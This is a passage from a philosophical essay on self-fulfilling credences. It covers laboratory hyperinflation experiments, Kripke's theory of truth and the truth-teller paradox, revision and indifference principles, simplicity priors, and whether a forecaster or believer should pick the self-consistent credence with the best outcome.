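This equals x when x is 2 or 3.5, so inflation of 100% and of 250% are both self-consistent. The slope is 0.4 at x = 2 and 2.5 at x = 3.5. If people start by expecting a factor of 3.4 and revise repeatedly, their expectation falls to 3.27, 3.04 and 2.71 on its way to 2. If they start at 3.6, it rises to 3.78, 4.46 and then 66, after which nobody will sell chips for money.

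If people instead have perfect foresight, the stable state becomes unstable and the unstable one becomes stable. Each generation must then predict the next period's inflation exactly, so an inflation factor of x must be followed by 5.5 − 7/x. Starting from 2.1, the factor rises to 2.17, 2.27 and 2.42, and eventually converges to 3.5. The theory alone therefore doesn't settle which state is stable, because that depends on how people actually revise their expectations, which takes evidence to find out.

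Marimon and Sunder (1993), in *Indeterminacy of Equilibria in a Hyperinflationary World*, ran such economies in a laboratory. Duffy (1998), in *Monetary Theory in the Laboratory*, describes the design. In each period some subjects were young, some were old, and the rest waited their turn. The young stated how many chips they would sell at various prices, and the old spent all their money, called francs. Subjects earned cash in proportion to the number of chips they held when young multiplied by the number they held when old. Those waiting earned cash for predicting inflation accurately. The experimenters played the government and told everyone that they would issue new francs each period to pay for a fixed number of chips.

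In every session, inflation stayed near the low state and never settled near the high state or exploded. Jasmina Arifovic later replicated the result. In many sessions, subjects roughly followed a rule of adjusting their last forecast by a fraction of its error, though no single rule of this kind explained all the sessions. Marimon and Sunder add that inflation often ended up somewhat below the low state, and that simple learning models do not account for some of the biases and uncertainty in the data.

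The learning model also allows the currency to collapse, and Denise Hazlett and a co-author produced this outcome in an experiment. According to Duffy, their government bought more chips each period for the first ten periods and then held its purchases constant, always at a level the economy could sustain. The currency collapsed in two of the three sessions with inexperienced subjects. In one of them, inflation reached 20,841% in period 16, and the young stopped accepting francs in period 17. Experienced subjects playing the same game always stayed close to the low state. In all the experiments of this type that Duffy reviews, subjects either reached low inflation or abandoned the currency, and never settled on the high state.

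This is good evidence that people don't settle on unstable expectations, but weaker evidence that stability is the reason. The low state is also better for everyone, so subjects who hoped for the best outcome might have ended up there too. The fit of the revision rules favours the learning explanation, and so do the collapses, since a preference for good outcomes wouldn't lead anyone to a worthless currency. The experiments concern what people do, so a philosopher who thinks 0.6 is a perfectly rational credence for the bank can accept every result and add only that people rarely hold that credence for long.

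### When several answers are stable

Learning sometimes leaves more than one candidate. Evans and Honkapohja mention models of growth and job search with several stable states, in which the economy can occasionally shift at random from near one state to near another.

Credences of 0 and 1 in the threshold truth-teller are both stable, and they tie on every measure of strength, with equally fast returns, equally wide basins and equal areas between the curve and the diagonal. The principle does rule out the price of about ½ that passes betting tests, because someone at 0.51 moves up to 1 and someone at 0.49 moves down to 0.

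In the Leap, f(p) = p, so revision never changes Bob's credence. If something moves it from 0.37 to 0.4, it stays at 0.4. Every credence is neutral, which means that errors neither shrink nor grow. A slight change to f can also eliminate all but one of the fixed points. If Bob's chance were 0.99 times his credence, the only fixed point would be 0. If it were 0.99 times his credence plus 0.01, the only fixed point would be 1.

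When every credence is self-fulfilling, none is more stable than the others, and early outcomes can determine where a credence settles. The king's adviser is in this position, because his credence that a prisoner will be executed becomes the chance of the execution. Suppose he sets his credence each morning to the share of earlier prisoners who were executed, and he has so far seen one execution and one pardon. He starts at ½ and moves to ⅔ or ⅓ after the next case. The mathematician George Pólya studied the same process using an urn with one ball of each colour, from which a ball is repeatedly drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. The share is certain to settle, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser will be very well calibrated wherever it settles, although luck in the early cases will have determined the value.

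Experiments confirm that the expectations people share can depend on past events. In *Expectationally Driven Market Volatility*, Marimon, Spear and Sunder (1993) looked for price cycles that exist only because people expect them. Such cycles appeared in their laboratory economies only after subjects had experienced a cycle caused by real shocks. Duffy explains that the subjects also saw a signal with no economic meaning of its own. They ignored it at first, but after it had coincided with real shocks for a while, it seemed to affect their expectations even once the shocks had stopped.

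Precedent can therefore be a separate selection principle, by which people keep the self-consistent credence they already hold. *Changing the Game* (2026) argues that an equilibrium inherited from the past may survive a reform that makes another one more attractive, because it is still an equilibrium and people can still coordinate on it. If the two editors both printed 10% last year, each has a reason to print 10% again, because each can expect the other to do so.

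The reason is weaker for a single newspaper that knows the outcome map. The map depends only on the current forecast, so a newspaper that has printed 90% for years can print 10% tomorrow and be exactly right. It doesn't have to lower its forecast gradually past the tipping point, printing numbers up to 5.4 points too high along the way. Past forecasts constrain the newspaper only if its readers would distrust a sudden change, and in that case the outcome map should have included those forecasts.

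## Choosing the simplest or least committed answer

Stability leaves 0 and 1 tied for the threshold truth-teller, and all the candidates tied in the Leap. When nothing favours one answer over another, a natural instinct is to keep things simple, but that can mean different things, which give different results for "This sentence is true". Asserting no more than you have to leaves the sentence without a truth value. Spreading belief evenly over the possibilities gives it a credence of 1/2. Favouring the hypothesis with the shortest description makes it true or false, depending on which of the two is shorter to state.

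### Kripke's construction

In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) imagined teaching the word "true" to someone who doesn't know it. The learner's only rule is to call a sentence true exactly when they would assert the sentence itself, and to deny that it is true exactly when they would deny the sentence.

At stage 0 she has no opinion about what is true, but she can already judge sentences that don't use the word "true", such as "Snow is white". At stage 1 she applies the rule to those judgements and accepts that "Snow is white" is true. At stage 2 she accepts that "'Snow is white' is true" is also true, and so on. After all the finite stages she pools her judgements, which lets her judge a claim about the whole series, such as "Every sentence in this series is true". She then applies the rule to the pooled judgements and continues as before.

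She also needs rules for compound sentences whose parts may not have a value yet. Kripke mainly uses those of the logician Stephen Kleene. "A or B" is true as soon as one part is true, false if both parts are false, and otherwise has no value. "Everything he said is true" is false as soon as one thing he said is false. Under these rules, later stages can add values but never change earlier ones. Because the number of sentences is limited, the learner eventually reaches a stage that adds nothing. Each sentence then has the same value as the claim that it is true, which is what defines a Kripke fixed point. This is the least fixed point, because any sentence that has a value here has the same value in every other Kripke fixed point. Kripke calls such sentences grounded.

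The truth-teller never gets a value. Suppose it did, and consider the first stage at which it had one. That can't be stage 0, because the learner doesn't yet apply "true" to anything. If the stage comes directly after another, she can judge "The truth-teller is true" only if she had already judged the truth-teller at the stage before. If she pools earlier judgements at this stage, one of them must already have been a verdict on the truth-teller. Either way, the truth-teller had a value at an earlier stage, which contradicts the assumption that this stage was the first. The same argument applies to the liar.

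Whether a sentence is grounded can depend on ordinary facts. If Moore had answered "yes, always" when Russell asked whether he told the truth, and had once lied about the weather, his answer would be false and grounded, because one lie refutes it. It would be ungrounded only if everything else he ever said was true.

The learner can't report that the truth-teller has no value by saying that it isn't true. Under her rule, denying that it is true would mean denying the truth-teller itself, which would give it a value.

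### The other Kripke fixed points

If the learner starts out believing that the truth-teller is true, and has no other opinions about truth, the rule never makes her give up that belief, so she ends up at a different fixed point, where the truth-teller is true. If she starts out believing that it is false, she ends up at one where it is false. Kripke calls the choice between true and false arbitrary. He reserves the word "paradoxical" for sentences, like the liar, that have no truth value in any fixed point.

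Walsh (2024) notes in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth* that there are infinitely many logically independent truth-tellers, and that for any finite number of them, every assignment of true, false or neither to them occurs in some fixed point. The number of choices therefore grows quickly, and ten truth-tellers allow 59,049 assignments.

Kripke also describes a way to go beyond the least fixed point without choosing arbitrarily. He calls a fixed point intrinsic if it never gives a sentence a value that conflicts with its value in another fixed point. For example, "Either this sentence or its negation is true" has no value in the least fixed point, but it can be called true without conflict because some fixed points make it true and none make it false. There is a largest intrinsic fixed point, which contains every value assigned by any intrinsic fixed point. The truth-teller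 still has no value there, because other fixed points disagree about it. "Either the truth-teller holds or its negation does" has no value there either. No fixed point makes that sentence false, but under Kleene's rules it can be true only if one of its halves is, so accepting it would require choosing a value for the truth-teller.

This last result seems too cautious, and Kripke mentions an alternative from Bas van Fraassen, called supervaluation. A sentence then counts as true if ordinary two-valued logic makes it true however the gaps are filled. "Either the truth-teller holds or its negation does" counts as true, while the truth-teller still has no value. But supervaluation adds complexity. Dopico, Nicolai and Stern (2025) explain in *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* that no system of axioms can single out exactly the supervaluational fixed points, even if we take the whole numbers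 for granted. They give axioms for simpler variants that keep the truths of logic, but some of these variants allow an "A or B" to count as true when neither half is true and the whole sentence isn't a truth of logic or arithmetic.

Other recent theories also leave the truth-teller neither true nor false, though for different reasons. Jiang's method of counting fixed points gives it no truth value because its function has two fixed points. Unlike Kripke's least fixed point, the method makes "This sentence is either true or not true" true, because the function for that sentence returns 1 whichever value we suppose, so 1 is its only fixed point. In *A unified theory of truth and paradox*, Rossi objects to treating the truth-teller like the liar, because the liar is forced to take an intermediate value, whereas the truth-teller isn't forced to take any particular value. Rossi therefore gives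 truth-tellers a special value, which records that more than one ordinary value would fit. This describes the problem more accurately than a gap does, but it doesn't help us choose among the ordinary values.

### When the starting guess decides

In the revision theory of truth, which Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger developed separately in 1982, you start by guessing whether each sentence is true or false. You then work out what value each sentence would have if the guess were right, use those values as the new guess, and repeat. The liar alternates between true and false forever, while the truth-teller keeps whatever value it had in the first guess. The theory gives no reason to prefer any first guess, so it gives no reason to prefer either value for the truth-teller.

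*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) extends the method to credences. One version, which builds on work by Hannes Leitgeb, bases a sentence's probability on how often the sentence has been true in the sequence so far. The liar is true at every other stage, so its frequency tends to 1/2, while the truth-teller's frequency is 1 or 0 from the start. Another version replaces each credence with the chance it produces, as in the newspaper's repeated revision. In this version, the starting credence for the threshold truth-teller determines whether a reasoner ends up at 0 or 1.

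Campbell-Moore also gives an accuracy-based rationale for this process. If a reasoner judges the facts by her current credences, the most accurate credence under a strictly proper scoring rule is the next step of the revision. This explains why she should move from 0.7 to 1, but not why she should have started at 0.7.

### Least truth and least information

Logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and a computer derives their consequences, has its own truth-teller, the rule "p if p". Programmers often interpret a set of rules by its least model, which is built by starting with nothing true and adding a statement only when a rule derives it. The only rule for p requires p to be true already, so p is never added and is false. The greatest model is built by starting with everything true and removing whatever no rule supports. The rule "p if p" supports p as long as p is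 true, so p stays true.

For many purposes the least model is the sensible one. If no flight to Lisbon follows from the entries in an airline's database, a customer should conclude that there isn't one. Fitting (1994), in *A Theory of Truth that prefers falsehood*, brings the idea back to philosophy. He suggests that perhaps we should take the truth-teller to be false, since nothing supports it except itself. He doesn't argue that this is correct, and he points out that an equally well-behaved theory prefers truth.

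Fitting's paper shows that "least" has two senses here. We can order truth values by information, with no value at the bottom and "true" and "false" both above it, or by truth, with "false" at the bottom, no value in the middle and "true" at the top. Kripke's least fixed point is lowest in information, and the least model is lowest in truth. Calling the truth-teller false is a definite commitment, so someone who wants to assert as little as possible has no reason to do it.

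The result of preferring falsehood also depends on whether we apply the preference to a sentence or to its negation. The sentence "The negation of this sentence is not true" can consistently be either true or false, like the truth-teller. Its negation in effect says that the negation itself is true, so the negation is a truth-teller. If we prefer the negation to be false, the original sentence is true. The preference also leaves some choices open. If two sentences each say that the other is not true, one must be true and the other false, but both assignments satisfy Fitting's definition.

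### What "no value" means for someone who must bet

If the plain truth-teller has no truth value, the price of a bet on it should depend on the bet's terms. A bet that pays $1 only if the sentence is true is worth nothing, while one that pays $1 unless the sentence is false is worth $1. So it is still possible to bet on a sentence that has no truth value. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) extends the Dutch book argument to Kleene's three-valued logic.

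The two contracts correspond to the two ends of a range of probabilities. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, extends Kripke's construction to sentences about probability. Grounded sentences still have a single probability, but some other sentences have only a range. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities, and a sentence is true in one, false in another and without a value in the third. Its probability then ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. The claim that its probability is at least 0.3 is true, the claim that it is at least 0.7 is false, and the claim that it is at least 0.5 has no value. For the liar and the truth-teller, including the threshold version, the range is from 0 to 1.

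In a variant from the 2016 thesis, a reasoner's state is a set of credences. A set is stable if replacing each member with the chance it produces gives back the same set. The threshold truth-teller has three stable sets: 0 alone, 1 alone, and the pair of 0 and 1. This makes the original problem worse by adding candidates. For the bank run, the three fixed points can form seven stable sets, and some sets containing other credences are also stable. In the Leap, every set is stable.

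We can restore a unique answer by applying Kripke's idea and taking the largest stable set, which commits the reasoner to as little as possible. For the bank, we start with every credence from 0 to 1 and repeatedly keep only those that some credence in the current range would produce. The range shrinks to between 8.1% and 94.6%, then to between 9.3% and 92.6%, and eventually to between 10% and 90%. For the Leap, the set remains everything from 0 to 1, and for the threshold truth-teller, it shrinks to just 0 and 1 after one step. The rule is definite and doesn't favour an event over its opposite.

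But these answers are nearly useless. A newspaper that prints "between 10% and 90%" tells depositors almost nothing. Someone who buys only below her lowest credence and sells only above her highest won't trade a truth-teller share at any price between $0 and $1. She can't lose money that way, but only because she doesn't trade.

There are also technical problems. Under Kleene's rules, "the liar or its negation" doesn't get a probability of 1, so the ordinary laws of probability fail. With sets of credences, each member obeys those laws, but Campbell-Moore points out that the sets have gaps. For the threshold truth-teller, the set contains only 0 and 1. The usual accounts of betting with imprecise credences work better if we fill in the gap, but then the set would include 1/2, which isn't the chance that any credence produces. Imprecise states are also hard to score. Campbell-Moore reports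 that no strictly proper measure of inaccuracy gives each one a single number.

A more basic problem is that a reasoner who declines to pick a credence in the threshold truth-teller may settle its truth by declining. The sentence is "My credence in this sentence is above 1/2". If her state is the whole range from 0 to 1, her credence isn't above 1/2, so on a plain reading the sentence is false. Once she notices this, she should drop to 0. If the sentence is instead "My credence in this sentence is not below 1/2", it still has fixed points at 0 and 1. But the undecided reasoner's credence isn't below 1/2, so this sentence is true and she should move to 1. Campbell-Moore credits Jack Spencer with a related objection, that a reasoner whose state is a set of credences should be able to recognise that it is, and that this brings the paradoxes back.

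When a reasoner's own credence settles a sentence, the thesis recommends that she bet according to what her credence makes true, even if the resulting price differs from the credence. By this rule, an undecided reasoner who must bet should pay nothing for a share in the "above 1/2" sentence and up to $1 for a share in the "not below 1/2" sentence. She would break even at those prices, but because they are definite, she is only nominally uncommitted.

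Suspending judgement makes more sense for the liar than for the truth-teller. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, defends it as the rational response to a liar sentence about one's own credence. Every definite credence in such a sentence is wrong as soon as one holds it, so having none looks like an improvement. With the truth-teller, two credences would be exactly right, and someone who suspends judgement gives up both, as Drake argued about Ian and his illness.

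One can also keep classical logic and precise credences but give up some self-knowledge. In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) combine the ordinary laws of probability with a rule that anything provable has probability 1. They show that adding the axiom that an agent who is certain of something is certain that she is certain of it makes the system inconsistent. The problem arises with a sentence that says its own probability is not 1. If the agent were certain of it, she would be certain that its probability was 1, and therefore certain that it was false. So she isn't certain of it. But that is what the sentence says, so we have proved it, and its probability must be 1, which is a contradiction.

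The reasoners in the running cases know their own credences. A reasoner without this self-knowledge might be able to hold a credence of 1/2 in the threshold truth-teller, because she might not know her credence precisely enough to see that it is wrong. The logical inductor that hovers near 1/2 is in a similar position. In one of the models that Cieśliński and colleagues use to prove consistency, every probability is 0, 1/2 or 1, and 1/2 serves as a label for sentences that are neither believed nor disbelieved.

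### Spreading belief evenly

According to the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them equal credence. If there are two, each gets 1/2. A credence of 1/2 is still precise, however modest it looks, and in self-fulfilling cases it affects the outcome just as any other credence would.

For the threshold truth-teller, a credence of 1/2 isn't a fixed point, because holding it makes the sentence false. In the Leap, 1/2 is a fixed point but the least accurate one, with an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If Bob stays neutral, each result has a chance of 1/2, whereas if he were certain of either result, he would be right.

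For the bank, the principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "run" and "no run", the forecast is 50%, which is slightly too high. If we give equal weight to the three self-consistent forecasts, their average is 53.3%, but publishing that forecast produces a 51.7% chance of a run. If the possibilities are that the bank survives, fails or is bought by a rival, each gets a third. Philosophers have long made this objection to the principle in ordinary cases. Here, the divisions also lead to forecasts that the newspaper can see are wrong.

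The principle suits cases where someone doesn't know a fact that is already settled, such as which of two cups hides a coin. Suppose an outsider knows only that a woman has a self-consistent credence in her own threshold truth-teller. He doesn't know whether it is 0 or 1, so he can reasonably have a credence of 1/2 that her sentence is true, and his credence doesn't affect her sentence. She can't do the same, because the sentence is about her own credence and adopting 1/2 would make it false. Until she has a credence, there is also no fact about its value for either of them to discover.

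One repair is to consider only fixed points and choose the one nearest to 1/2. This is Reaber's "nearest" rule, which picks 0.6 for the bank, the only forecast that the accuracy and stability principles both rule out. The rule would need strong independent support to outweigh that. Calling 60% the more modest forecast doesn't provide it, because a forecaster who publishes 60% knows the outcome map as well as one who publishes 10%, and is just as confident that her number is right.

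### Favouring the shortest hypothesis

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a formula. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program and gave a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Predictions are weighted averages over the hypotheses that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

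Suppose a reasoner faces a new threshold truth-teller every day and considers only two hypotheses, that they are all true and that they are all false. In her programming language, "true" is a basic term and "false" is defined as "not true". The first hypothesis takes 20 bits to write and the second takes 21, so she gives the first twice the weight of the second. Her credence in the first day's sentence is therefore 2/3. Because that is above 1/2, the sentence is true. This refutes the second hypothesis, so her credence in each later sentence is 1.

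A second reasoner uses a language in which "false" is basic and "true" means "not false", so the lengths are reversed. Her first credence is 1/3, the sentence is false, and from then on her credence is 0. Both reasoners follow the same rule and predict every later sentence perfectly. Their credences differ only because their languages treat different words as basic.

Defenders of simplicity weightings have a good answer to this kind of objection in ordinary cases. Translating hypotheses from one language into another adds at most a fixed number of bits, so it changes their relative weights by at most a fixed factor, which evidence eventually outweighs. If the better hypothesis starts ten bits behind, it is at a disadvantage of 1,024 to 1, but ten observations are enough to cancel this if it predicted each with certainty and its rival gave each only even odds. With truth-tellers, however,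 the evidence never corrects the initial weights, because it agrees with whichever hypothesis they favoured. The optimist and pessimist traders in the logical induction algorithm had the same effect.

The two reasoners have also left out the best hypothesis, which is that each sentence is true exactly when their credence in it is above 1/2. This holds on every day in both languages. A reasoner who accepts it understands the situation completely, but she can't work out from it which credence to have. Simplicity has helped her find the outcome map, but it doesn't give her a way to choose among the map's fixed points.

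The same difficulty arises outside programming languages. Let p be the credence in the threshold truth-teller and q = 1 − p the credence in its negation. The negation is true when p is at most 1/2, which is when q is at least 1/2. So the negation is another threshold truth-teller, apart from the borderline case of exactly 1/2. If we exchange "true" and "false" throughout, we get the same problem with 0 and 1 reversed. A rule that treats the two descriptions alike therefore can't choose 0 or 1, unless it relies on the borderline case. The same holds in the Leap, where Bob's chance of falling equals his credence that he will fall.

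The bank is different because its outcome map isn't symmetrical. If we forecast survival instead of a run, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The area measure of stability favours a 10% forecast of a run and a 90% forecast of survival, which are the same forecast. A rule of choosing the smaller number would fail this test, as the penalty on large predictions did.

Answering "no" by default is sensible for someone who doesn't know how depositors behave. Very few of the events we could describe for tomorrow will happen, so "no" is usually right, as it is for flights that aren't in the database. Someone might therefore favour falsehood over truth, or survival over a run, since a run needs a cause and a bank that survives just carries on as before. But this default rests on evidence about how often such events happen, and the outcome map already includes everything relevant about this bank.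 After a 90% forecast, the chance of a run is 90%, however rare runs are elsewhere.

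## Choosing the credence with the best outcome

Clearing the chasm and falling into it are symmetric in Bob's outcome map, so a rule that uses only the map can't choose between them. But Bob would much rather land on the far side. According to the outcome principle, when several credences are self-consistent, a reasoner should hold the one with the best consequences.

### James's climber

William James describes a precursor of Bob's leap in an 1882 essay reprinted in *The Will to Believe*. A climber in the Alps is stuck where his only escape is a terrible jump. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he is hopeful and confident, he will make a jump he might otherwise miss. If he is afraid, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall. James advises him, "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself", but notes that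 if he doubts, he will also be right, because he will die.

James was arguing against the mathematician William Clifford, who held that it is wrong to believe anything, even something true, without scientific evidence. In one version of the story, the climber has just read Clifford, thinks it would be sinful to trust his own ability before testing it, and falls as a result. James adds that doubt isn't neutral here, since a climber who waits for evidence helps cause his own death.

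Another of James's arguments fits the bank example better. Some of his contemporaries proposed to call good whatever is destined to survive. James replied that this standard is useless to anyone whose own help decides what survives, because she can't wait to see what survives before deciding what to help. The newspaper's forecaster likewise can't find out how likely a run is before deciding what to print, because the likelihood depends on what she prints.

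James also limited the role of preference to cases where the fact depends partly on the believer's faith in it. He thought preference would have this role even if everything is determined in advance, since the belief would still be one of the conditions that produce the fact. But the movements of the stars and the facts of history are the same whatever anyone wants, and he thought preference could only cloud judgement about them.

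Bob knows exactly how his credence affects his chances, while James's climber has to guess. So James has to defend believing something on little evidence, whereas a defender of the outcome principle only has to defend choosing among credences that Bob knows would be correct.

### What the principle settles

Suppose a run would cost the bank's depositors £10 million. The expected cost is £1 million if the newspaper prints a forecast of 10%, £6 million if it prints 60% and £9 million if it prints 90%, so it should print 10%. That forecast would be accurate, because printing it makes the chance of a run 10%. Printing 0% would cut the chance slightly further, to 8.1%, but the forecast would then be wrong, and the principle applies only to fixed points.

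In the Leap, Bob's prospects improve steadily as his credence rises, so he should be certain that he will clear the chasm. Both verdicts decide between credences that are equally accurate. Normally, nothing of value depends on whether the threshold truth-teller is true, so the principle ranks credences of 0 and 1 equally. But if a friend promises the reasoner £10 should the sentence turn out true, she should have a credence of 1.

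The principle gives the same answer whether the newspaper forecasts a run or the bank's survival, unlike the lopsided scoring rules and the preference for small numbers. Depositors lose the same money in a run under either forecast, so a 10% chance of a run is best in both versions. The preference about banks is also stated openly rather than hidden in a measure of accuracy, so other people can dispute it.

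The outcome principle sometimes conflicts with accuracy. For the bank with fixed points at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95, the most accurate forecast is 95%, but the best one for depositors is 40%. The defender of accuracy treated the harm to depositors as a separate, practical matter, whereas on the outcome principle that harm helps determine which forecast is rational.

Oesterheld and colleagues endorse the principle, with reservations, for oracle AIs, which make predictions but don't pursue goals of their own. They think such a system ideally wouldn't consider how to influence the world at all. Failing that, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones, if there are any good ones. But a system that does this needs some view of what is good, which gives it something like the goals an oracle was supposed to lack.

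They also suggest using a system that reports a fixed point only when there is exactly one and it is desirable. People can sometimes create that situation themselves. Suppose the government offers the newspaper's bank a guarantee that makes a run three percentage points less likely after any forecast. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the curve was never more than 2.2 points above the diagonal, so the guarantee moves it below the diagonal there and removes the two higher fixed points. The only self-consistent forecast left is about 5.6%, so the government has made the value judgement and the forecaster only has to find that number.

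### Arntzenius's rule

A general version of the principle comes from decision theory. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. In one of his examples, taken from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to do this unless he is one himself, so pressing the button is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is. Not pressing it is worth 0.

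Johnny thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing the button has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But he also thinks that 90% of people who would press it are psychopaths. Once he has decided to press it, he should be 90% confident that he is a psychopath. The expected value of pressing it is then 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, so he regrets the decision before he has acted on it.

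Arntzenius's solution is the kind of gradual deliberation that Greaves adapted for Bob. As Johnny becomes more confident that he will press the button, he also becomes more worried that he is a psychopath, until he reaches an equilibrium where the two options look equally good. If x is his credence that he is a psychopath, this happens when 10(1 − x) − 100x = 0, so x is 1/11, or about 9%, and he is about 10% confident that he will press the button. On Arntzenius's tentative view, which he admits is odd, decision theory evaluates these credences about what one will do, not the actions themselves.

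Some problems have several equilibria. Suppose a predictor who is never wrong has put £100 behind the left-hand door if she expected you to open that one, or £10 behind the right-hand door if she expected you to open that one. If you are certain that you will open a particular door, you expect the money to be behind it and nothing behind the other, so you have no reason to reconsider. This is true of both doors, even though one gets you £100 and the other £10. There is also an unstable equilibrium with a credence of 1/11 in going left, at which each door has an expected value of about £9. If you start with a lower credence than that, the right-hand door looks better, and deliberating makes you more confident that you will open it, until you settle on the £10.

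Arntzenius thinks it would be unfortunate if an ideally rational person ended up in a worse equilibrium because of where she happened to start. So he adds the condition that she is always in an equilibrium whose utility is at least as high as that of any other equilibrium. In this example, she is certain that she will go left. If we apply the condition to Bob and count his survival as part of the utility, he is certain that he will clear the chasm.

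### Greaves's bank balance

Greaves objects that the condition permits wishful thinking. Suppose you have £2,000 in the bank. Believing that you have £2,000 is an equilibrium, but so is believing that you have £100,000. If you are certain that you have £100,000, you regard your belief as perfectly accurate, and your own calculations give you no reason to abandon it. You also expect to be better off than someone who believes she has £2,000. If rational people are always in the best equilibrium, it seems that you should believe you have £100,000.

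The example relies on a weak sense of equilibrium. The belief that your balance is £100,000 is in equilibrium only because you assess it using that same belief. When a belief has no effect on the facts, every coherent credence passes this test under a strictly proper scoring rule. A fixed point of the outcome map must meet the stricter condition of matching the chance it actually produces. Your balance is £2,000 whatever you believe, so the chance that it is £100,000 is 0 at every credence, and the map's only fixed point is 0.

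Arntzenius might block the objection too. He says that the most natural way to revise during deliberation is to keep your credences conditional on each action unchanged. If you revise this way and start out certain that you have £2,000 whatever you do, you will stay certain of it. But he doesn't make this part of his theory, so the objection shows that the theory needs some such restriction.

We can also change the example so that the belief does produce the money. Suppose a benefactor with a mind-reading machine will instantly top up your account to £100,000 if you are certain that it contains £100,000, and will otherwise leave it alone. Credences of 0 and 1 are then both fixed points. The advice to believe that you have £100,000 no longer seems absurd, because you would be right and would have the money.

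So the objection doesn't apply to cases like the Leap, but it does show a limit of the principle. It would be a mistake to choose your belief about the benefactor in the same way. It would be very pleasant if he existed, but whether he does doesn't depend on what you believe. Similarly, a patient may hope that optimism cures her disease. Under the principle, she should be optimistic if she knows that it does, but the principle doesn't give her a reason to believe that it does if she doesn't know. This matters in practice because people rarely know the outcome map as well as Bob does, and they can easily persuade themselves that believing what they want to believe will help.

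### Reasons of the wrong kind

Many philosophers deny that the benefits of a belief can be reasons for holding it, even when the belief would be true. If someone offers you £1,000 to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to want that belief, and perhaps to try to acquire it through hypnosis, but you still have no reason to think that the number is even. Similarly, the fact that falling would be terrible doesn't seem to help Bob work out whether he will fall.

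This objection has little force for the newspaper. Printing a forecast is an action, and everyone agrees there can be practical reasons for actions. The forecaster chooses to print 10% because she wants the bank to survive. But once the paper is out, she bases her belief that there is a 10% chance of a run on evidence, namely the outcome map and what she printed.

Bob has no such intermediate step, because his credence itself affects the jump. He can say that the evidence shows every credence would be correct, so he can use his wishes to choose among them without going against the evidence. The critic can reply that a wish still isn't evidence, even when the evidence doesn't settle the choice.

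But the critic can't name a credence that the evidence supports better. She would presumably let Bob give himself a pep talk, since that is an action. She would presumably also agree that the confidence it produced would match his chances. The remaining disagreement is whether to call his confidence a rational belief or just a useful one. That is a smaller dispute than the one about the number of stars, where the useful belief might be false.

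Bob may also be unable to make himself confident. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare report Rae Langton's worry about whether anyone can form a self-fulfilling belief because she is confident that it is self-fulfilling, and mention James's leap in this connection. Bob's doubt would be self-fulfilling too, so knowing how the case works doesn't move him towards confidence. James's climber doesn't reason his way to confidence either. He is already hopeful, and his hope makes him sure. By the principle, confidence can still be the best state for Bob to be in, just as a doctor can say that it would be best for a patient to be calm, but Bob may find this advice hard to follow.

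### Deciding and predicting

A forecaster who picks the credence with the best consequences seems to be deciding what will happen, not only predicting it. David Velleman's account of intention makes this complaint more precise. He defines an intention as a self-fulfilling belief motivated by a desire for it to come true.

The same notes explain why desire is part of the definition. An insomniac expects to stay awake, his expectation keeps him awake, and he realises this. But he doesn't intend to stay awake, because he doesn't want to. If he had the expectation because he wanted to stay awake, calling it an intention would be much more plausible.

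Like the insomniac, a newspaper that has drifted to 90% by repeatedly revising its forecast may know that the forecast is keeping the chance of a run high, and regret this. A newspaper that prints 10% because it wants the bank to survive, and knows that the forecast will help, comes close to meeting Velleman's definition. So does Bob if he is certain of clearing the chasm because he wants to live. If Velleman is right, Bob's certainty is an intention as well as a belief, and desires are widely accepted as the right kind of reason for an intention. Bob can't defend his certainty this way if intentions aren't beliefs, as Velleman's critics argue.

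Some philosophers hold that while you are deliberating about what to do, you can't rationally have credences about what you will do. One argument is that if someone offers you a bet that you will order tea, you can take it at almost any price and then order tea, so the price you would pay doesn't show how likely you thought tea was beforehand. If these philosophers are right, Arntzenius's theory would have a problem, because it requires Johnny to have credences about pressing the button while he is still making up his mind. The forecaster, too, would have no credence in a run until she had chosen her forecast.

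*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects this view, which it attributes to Wolfgang Spohn, Isaac Levi and others. It points out that if the view were true, people would have gaps in their credences whenever they deliberated, which would cause problems for standard accounts of conditional probability and of how to revise beliefs. The bet on tea doesn't seem decisive either. Because a bet can change what you do, its price is a poor measure of your credence before the offer, but you might still have had one.

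If deciding and predicting can go together, the complaint is about the forecaster's authority to decide for other people. Bob is deciding about his own life, whereas the newspaper is partly deciding whether other people keep their savings, while appearing only to report on the bank.

### Whose outcome counts

The principle doesn't specify whose interests determine which outcome is best. Suppose a newspaper owner prefers bank failures because they sell papers. By the owner's values, the best fixed point is 90%.

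Readers couldn't detect this by checking the paper's record; they would need to know the outcome map. If the paper prints 90% for each of 1,000 such banks and a rival prints 10% for each of another 1,000, about 900 banks in the first group and 100 in the second will suffer runs. Both papers are perfectly calibrated and have the same average Brier loss, 0.09, but the first has helped to cause about 800 more runs.

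This qualifies the claim that a self-consistent forecast deceives nobody. The number is right, but readers who see 90% may conclude that the bank is badly run, even though the paper could have printed 10% and been just as right. An honest forecaster could publish all three fixed points and explain her choice, but that might change how readers respond, and she would then need a new outcome map.

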